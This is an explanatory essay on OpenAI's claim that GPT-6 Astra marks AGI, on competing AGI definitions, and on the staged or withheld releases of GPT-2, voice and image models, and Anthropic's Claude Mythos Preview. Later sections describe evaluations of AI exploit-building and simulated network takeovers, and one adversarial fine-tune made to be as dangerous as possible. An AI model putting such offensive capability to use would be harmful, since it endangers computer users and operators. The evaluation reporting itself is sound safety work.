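OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from a report in *The New Stack*. Speaking for himself, Brockman was firmer, saying "I think we're there", according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6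 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI itself was more careful. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed its test scores. NDTV and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both noted that the official documents did not formally declare AGI. Other outlets attributed the claim to OpenAI itself. The summary above Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* read, "OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI." It is hard to blame the journalists, since OpenAI's president had said so at the company's own briefing on Astra and chose to end on that line.

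A few days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a *Guardian* summary repeated in Ainauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) adds that he said it on a podcast and also called AGI "a very poorly defined term". That blog post's narrator calls itself a model, so the longer quotation deserves some caution.

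Altman and Brockman both think the term AGI has no firm meaning, so they contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Altman concludes that people should ignore the term, while Brockman seems to conclude that he may use it as he likes. Siegler agrees that AGI has become a marketing term but still found the declaration flippant, because OpenAI had spent years giving the term significance.

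Brockman thought Astra was special because it could use a computer. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw this ability as a possible start of the AGI era, and now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, traces the idea of a computer-using agent to OpenAI's early days, when researchers discussed training an agent to work as people do, from the pixels on a screen with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that can operate any program a person can needs no special connection to each one, and could in principle do any job that people do at a desk.

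That argument has merit, but OpenAI's own figures make Astra an odd place to set the threshold. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. If the criterion is using a computer well, Sol was already close to Astra, and the main improvement was speed.

### A test with AGI in its name

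The launch post also gave Astra a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). Earlier in 2026, leading models could hardly play these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

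Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Willison pointed out that the adapter run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000.

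The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with its maker's software around it. Either is a huge increase from half a per cent. Franzen warns that such software can contribute a lot, noting that in August the chip maker Nvidia had reported 100% on the public set of games with its own system built around a model.

*Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five other numbers in it had changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

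The ARC Prize foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported. François Chollet, the other co-founder, had argued since 2024, before this result, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard a perfect score on one test proves little, because the designers may well find another test that people pass and models fail.

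Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. If Astra's score made it AGI, then these two models are AGI as well. Yet Demis Hassabis, whose company built Argon, still estimated in October that AGI was two to three years away.

### One model, nine answers

Before companies took up the term, a small group of researchers rallied around AGI in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes how people later began to conflate generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, with how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general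 but barely articulate.

The loosest definition of AGI requires only generality. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas accepts that these models learn only to predict the next word, but he thinks that predicting text well requires learning a great deal about the world it describes.

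Hanna and Bender (2025) take the opposite view in *The Myth of AGI*. They describe chatbots as good only at predicting words from other words, and think that talk of AGI passes this off as the ability to do science or fix social services. Their description of chatbots was already doubtful in 2025, and it is very hard to defend for a model that lays out circuit boards, works out the rules of unfamiliar games and helps to improve a theorem, whatever one thinks of the term AGI.

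Several definitions also set a level of ability. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind including Shane Legg, proposed a scale for systems that handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person or does slightly better. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. There are three higher levels, the last for a system that outperforms everyone. The paper rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging. Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and used "powerful AI" instead in his October 2024 essay.

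The table compares Astra with these definitions and a few others, listed roughly from loosest to strictest. The verdicts are judgements, and some are close.

| Definition | What a system must do | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for | Yes, and so did the chatbots of 2023 |
| DeepMind, "Emerging" | Match an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks | Yes |
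| DeepMind, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Probably |
| Legg, "Minimal AGI" | Do all the mental tasks one would expect of a typical person | Not according to Legg |
| OpenAI's charter | Work with high autonomy and outperform people "at most economically valuable work" | No if physical work counts; unproven for desk work |
| Chollet | Leave nobody able to devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Not shown |
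| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and work alone for days or weeks | Perhaps in mathematics, not across most fields |
| Hassabis | Have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity | No |
| Joscha Bach | Learn and reason better than people do, after reading far less | No |

The verdicts for "Competent" and "Minimal AGI" differ because "Competent" concerns performance on most tasks, while "Minimal AGI" concerns gaps in ability. A system that beats the median professional at nine tasks in ten can still fail at something any adult could do. Legg's opinion has to be inferred from his forecast. In late November 2026, almost three months after Astra went on sale, he was still forecasting when Minimal AGI would come, which implies he thought it had not yet arrived.

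OpenAI's charter definition leaves unclear whether "most" work means most tasks, most jobs or most wages. Nursing, cooking and building are economically valuable, and Astra can do none of them. The case for calling Astra AGI is much stronger if only work at a computer counts, but it fails more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, so it does not obviously outperform the people who do such work for a living. Constantin notes that OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". That wording omits the charter's references to work and autonomy.

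The same observation can support calling Astra AGI under one definition and count against it under another. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Speed matters a great deal under the charter definition, because an employee who does the same work in a tenth of the time outperforms the others. For Hassabis, the missing creative spark is decisive. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Nobody can run that test on Astra, because its training data included relativity.

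Bach's objection differs from the others because better results would not answer it. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. This standard concerns how a machine learns, and a system could do every job without meeting it. The standard is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how Astra will affect the job market.

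### When a declaration moved money

For several years OpenAI had to be more careful with the term "AGI", because its contract with Microsoft depended on it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, but only to what it built before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, and Microsoft would have no right to systems built after that. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it.

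In a leaked agreement cited by Hanna and Bender, the two companies also defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This makes no sense as a definition of intelligence, since a mediocre product with excellent salespeople could qualify while a superhuman system given away for free would not. It is sensible as a contract term, because accountants can verify profit but have no way to verify intelligence. It also meant that OpenAI's board could not cut off its biggest investor just by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

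In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing them when OpenAI made such a declaration. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

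OpenAI and Microsoft have since revised the agreement again, and Brockman's answer at the briefing confirms that AGI no longer triggers anything in it. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's cloud had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside developers until AGI. When OpenAI released Astra, it planned to sell access through Amazon's cloud as well, according to Franzen.

So OpenAI's president, Brockman, announced the AGI era only once the announcement had no contractual consequences. Under the original contract, a formal declaration would have been fairly credible, because it would have started a fight with the company's main backer. Under the 2025 terms, a panel could have publicly rejected it. By September 2026 OpenAI faced neither risk, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the company believed. But the lack of contractual consequences also means Brockman can't have been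 trying to free OpenAI from Microsoft.

Hanna and Bender argue more broadly that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of those trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. The $100 billion clause is a clear example, but the other definitions fit less well. Under Hassabis's strict standard, Google couldn't claim AGI with a model that does about as well as Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If we also call strict definitions self-serving, because a distant goal keeps investors paying, we can't use the charge to decide which companies to distrust.

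### Vague on purpose?

Many words have several related meanings, and most do no harm. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) distinguishes this "innocent polysemy" from the strategic kind, in which a speaker benefits from using a word with two meanings at once. In one form, which the paper calls "glosslighting", a researcher or company gives a familiar word a narrow technical sense. The public hears the familiar sense and is impressed, but when a critic objects, the speaker retreats to the technical one.

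Their examples are everyday AI terms. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps. They left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but titled their paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Engineers often use "alignment", which suggests harmony between a machine and human values, to mean training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

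Brockman's remarks mostly follow this pattern. Anyone who saw "Welcome to the AGI era" in a headline would have taken it to mean that machines now match people. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a spiritual concept. An engineer can fall back on a narrow definition of "alignment", but Brockman had none for AGI and relied on the term's vagueness. This is even safer, because a critic can test a narrow definition and show that the system fails it.

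Much of this could be innocent, because young sciences often work with unsettled concepts. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 without committing himself to what a gene was, and biologists used it productively for decades before they knew what genes were made of. They still use it in more than one sense. AGI was also vague before there was money in it, when Goertzel and his colleagues were trying to get the idea taken seriously. Intelligence has many parts, and machines have acquired them in an unexpected order, so a machine can now meet one definition of AGI but not another that once seemed equivalent. Brockman may simply have answered a hard question honestly, with hedges that the headlines left out.

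LaCroix and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They count use of the word as "strategic" if its misleading effect is foreseeable and companies have an incentive to keep using it, even if nobody intends to deceive. Their argument therefore holds even if Brockman meant everything he said. But this definition also makes the accusation milder, because it would apply to a sincere speaker whose company profited from an unclear word.

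The science is young, which is a better excuse for a vague concept of AGI than for announcing AGI without defining it. A biologist who knows that "gene" has several meanings will normally say which one she is using when it matters. Brockman acknowledged that AGI was fuzzy, then used the term without choosing a meaning. He could have said that Astra was "Competent" on DeepMind's scale, or that it outperformed people at most work done on a computer. Outsiders could have begun testing either claim the same week.

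## What happened to the models that were withheld before 2026?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text. Given an invented line about stolen nuclear material in Cincinnati, it wrote a news report that quoted a non-existent US energy secretary. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one. People still bring up GPT-2 when a company says its model is too dangerous to release, usually to suggest that the warning is a false alarm.

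OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI named four ways to misuse such a model: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with fake or abusive posts, and sending spam and fraudulent emails. It therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the parameter values needed to run it).

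In that announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in it. The next day the *Independent* ran a report by Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had not known this model to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that it was worried about text generators in general.

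OpenAI was partly to blame for the headlines. It had briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing such models. It also let some news outlets try a demonstration, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. The headline exaggerated OpenAI's confidence, but OpenAI did withhold the model because people might misuse it.

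### Four versions in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy in public after six months, and announced no timetable. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. OpenAI's later report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presented the small February model as the first step of that process.

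| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, whose team was one of four that OpenAI allowed to study the unreleased versions. In their first experiment, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each version write 20 continuations, and showed people the three or four most readable. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the real article. For the scores in the table, they used a script to remove obviously faulty text instead of choosing the best samples by hand. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

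In August OpenAI wrote that findings like these made it more cautious. In November it cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model, although the increase since the May model was more than four times as large. The argument is sensible for a single step, but a company could use it to release anything, as long as each version was only slightly more convincing than the last.

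Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each. This showed that people could misuse the model, but OpenAI found little sign that anyone was doing so. It watched public forums and saw some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted this talk, so its own warning had probably spread the idea. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

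OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99% of the time, and advised websites to look at other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

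### The students who copied it

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that copying the model would cost about $50,000 for a month of computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

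He was about right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, published a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 and reported results close to OpenAI's on most of the texts they tried.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his own copy of GPT-2 on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He still didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he had come to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built a model that was. He gave up less than it might seem, because he had already found that his copy was much worse than the original, as he admitted in an *Addendum* to his account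 of the project. It was weaker than even the small version OpenAI had released in February.

OpenAI withheld the full model for more than two months after the Brown students had published theirs. By November other developers had also released larger models, so the restriction probably no longer protected anyone. OpenAI said it had continued in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

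### Publicity stunt or fire drill?

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

Howard raised the more serious objection that a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily spend $100,000 on a copy of the model, but a small research group could not. Withholding the model would therefore stop many of the people who might study it or build defences, but few of those most likely to do great harm with it. Still, Howard did not want OpenAI to publish without warning. Computer security researchers who find a flaw normally give others time to prepare before they reveal the details, and he thought AI researchers might need a similar custom. He admitted that he did not know whether OpenAI should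 release the model.

The Brown students argued that defenders needed large language models because these were the best tools for recognising machine-written text. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, did better than one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. OpenAI had also published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2 in May, so other researchers could train detectors without the full model. Withholding it still hindered open science, because those researchers couldn't study how it worked or adapt it to new uses.

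The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, arguing that AI research can continue safely only if developers think about misuse before they publish. On this view, nobody had to prove that GPT-2 was dangerous, because withholding it let developers practise while a mistake would still do little harm.

In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. In posts on X quoted by Nolan, he wrote that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned, just as it now recommends.

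The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI cited specific misuses as its reason for caution, and its announcement did not rely on AGI arriving suddenly. But he makes the process sound more planned than it was, since OpenAI did not describe a staged release until May.

In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman went further and called the fear about GPT-2 "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). He also credited that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. He considers this practice one of the most important things the company has figured out.

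Altman is right about the harm, since anyone could download the full GPT-2 model from November 2019 and no wave of disinformation is known to have followed. That is much better evidence than OpenAI's earlier search of public forums, which it did before it released the strongest version. But the lack of known harm does not show that OpenAI was wrong to delay at the time. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against concluding that OpenAI was stupid because it ended up looking silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was wrong.

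The delay left researchers without the model for some months, but the model had no urgent use. The delay could also achieve little, since making a copy of the model cost no more than a good car. It was on balance a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI's announcement made the model seem far more dangerous than anyone there had reason to believe.

### Pictures, voices and weapons

Other companies withheld models after GPT-2, or released them late or with extra protection. The table gives the companies' own reasons.

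| Model | Reason given | Who could check | What the company did | Comparable model from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Four research partners, and anyone who could build a copy | Released it in full after nine months | Brown students' copy, August 2019 |
| Google's image generators Imagen and Parti, May and June 2022 | Misuse, and stereotypes learned from web pictures | Nobody outside Google | Opened Imagen to cloud customers in 2023 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
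| Meta's speech generator Voicebox, June 2023 | Misuse | Nobody outside Meta, which published a paper and recordings | Offered a public demonstration of a successor, Audiobox, that December | ElevenLabs, already on sale |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | Impersonation, especially in an election year | A few chosen partners | Still restricted access a year later | ElevenLabs, already on sale |
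| Microsoft's speech generator VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Impersonation | Nobody outside Microsoft, which published a paper and recordings | Announced no plans for a product | ElevenLabs, already on sale |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with biological and chemical weapons | Anyone with safeguards on, invited testers with them off | Released it at once under stricter safeguards | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, with similar safeguards, July 2025 |
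| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests, because nobody can recall published weights | Outside experts who reviewed the tests, then anyone | Released it after about three and a half weeks | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, July 2025 |

The restrictions lasted anywhere from a few weeks to indefinitely, and their length does not seem to depend on how severe the feared harm was. Anthropic was worried about weapons that could kill thousands of people and released Claude Opus 4 without delay, while OpenAI kept Voice Engine from the public for over a year because it was worried about impersonation. A company can block requests about dangerous viruses without spoiling the product for most customers, but a voice cloner is harder to protect this way because its purpose is to imitate voices.

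When a company withheld a model, people could usually get something similar elsewhere. Google had competition within three months. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a capable image generator, in August 2022, and five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its own generator, DALL-E 2. The start-up ElevenLabs offered voice cloning to the public before Meta, OpenAI or Microsoft announced the models in the table. These alternatives were not always as good as the withheld models. Microsoft claimed that VALL-E 2 was the first system of its kind to match human speech, and it needed only a three-second recording, as Clark reported in *Import AI 377*. But a fraudster only needs a voice cloner good enough to fool somebody on the telephone.

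For the same reason, the companies' warnings about AI-generated images and voices came true even though most of the companies withheld their own models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The charity's analysts judged nearly 3,000 of these to be criminal images of child sexual abuse. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs.

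Google and OpenAI were right about what the technology could do, even though other companies' products did the damage, so it would be odd to call their warnings hype. Restricting their own models kept the two companies from contributing to some of the harm and perhaps reduced it a little, but could not prevent it.

The harms OpenAI had predicted for GPT-2 came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, whose operators had used its models to write comments and articles. It judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. By then, according to Willison (2024), anyone could train a model in GPT-2's class for about $20.

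Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark 2024) that he and his colleagues had been "wild-eyed technologists" who made very confident claims. In a passage that Willison quotes, he argues that well-informed forecasts of AI's harms tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters are bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely. He considers this a big problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify policies now. The record on text fits his view well, but the record on images fits it less well, because serious abuse followed within about a year of Google's warning.

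### From imagined harms to measured ones

In 2019 OpenAI had to imagine what people might do with GPT-2, but by 2025 companies were measuring what their models could do before deciding how to release them. In a small trial, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

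No biological attack is publicly known to have involved Claude Opus 4. Unlike the quiet years after GPT-2's full release, this is weak evidence of whether the warning was justified, because Anthropic never offered the model to the public without those safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped someone, or nobody capable of an attack may have tried. A score on a written plan also does not measure the hardest part, which is making the weapon work.

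OpenAI could not rely on such safeguards for its open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Altman had already postponed the release in June 2025, saying that his researchers had made an unexpected advance. In July he postponed it again for safety tests. OpenAI then trained a version, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's rulebook, and the company released the original model on 5 August as gpt-oss.

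Some people suspected that OpenAI really wanted more time to improve the model, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the powerful Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the second delay. Both motives may have played a part. But OpenAI published its method and results along with the weights, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the attack and check whether the model stayed below the threshold.

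## Was Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of high-severity security flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said that AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using it safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

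The words "too dangerous to release" appear neither in that announcement nor in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The press supplied them, for example in a photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic claimed only that the public should not have the model until it had better safeguards, because some people would use it to break into computers. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks "remain low" and that its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, so a year of expensive break-ins at banks and hospitals would not necessarily have counted. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review.

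Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic invited about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and published a first report after 45. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

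### Finding a flaw and building an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that somebody could abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares an exploit to a lockpick. Someone who notices a design flaw in a lock still has to make a pick that uses it, which is a separate skill. Modern systems also have several locks, one behind another, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws.

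Many flaws are of little use to an attacker. In its announcement, Anthropic showcased a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. But in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

A defender can fix a flaw once someone finds it, but an attacker must also build an exploit for it. A model that only gets better at finding flaws therefore helps both sides. A model that gets better at building exploits helps attackers more, though it also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

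In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test used a simplified copy of the browser that lacked some of its defences, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over anyone's computer.

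Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. This anecdote is more worrying than the 181 exploits, because skilled attackers could already write exploits, while most people could not. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues confirmed in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that this ability had concerned them most.

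### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

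These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain first. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is more modest than Anthropic's claims about every major operating system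 might suggest, but many organisations are small and weakly defended.

Mythos Preview failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial systems. It later completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps explain such conflicting results. Anthropic had two versions of the model with the same name, an early one and a much stronger one that it gave to Glasswing partners in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose launch had caused no visible disaster. People who said that Mythos Preview was nothing special were therefore often right about the version in the test they cited. Several older tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

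Two harder benchmarks, built mainly by university researchers, appeared that spring. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and must turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model did so with the same set-up. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with two hours for each and some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, although the ExploitBench team checked its results and transcripts on that benchmark.

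Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen such benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the four-month gap between the two models is less certain than Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. Epoch AI's analysis is independent, but some of the most influential scores came from tests that Anthropic had run or designed.

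A seven-month lead also limits what Anthropic could achieve by withholding the model, since competitors would probably catch up in about that time. Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical for cybersecurity, five months after Anthropic's announcement.

### How many of the flaws were real?

Anthropic could publish few details in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. For some of them, it published digital fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had written the reports by that date. Carlini and colleagues admit that a fingerprint proves nothing about what a report contains.

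Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was sceptical. In *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she pointed out that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws) or compared the model with existing security tools. She added that withholding the model supported the company's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check its claims. Henry Ajder, another expert in the article, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and found the claims substantial.

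Tom's Hardware also objected, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. Security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reviews. A random sample of 198 would be large enough for a rough estimate, but Anthropic's practice was to send contractors the most severe findings, so the unchecked ones could easily have been less reliable.

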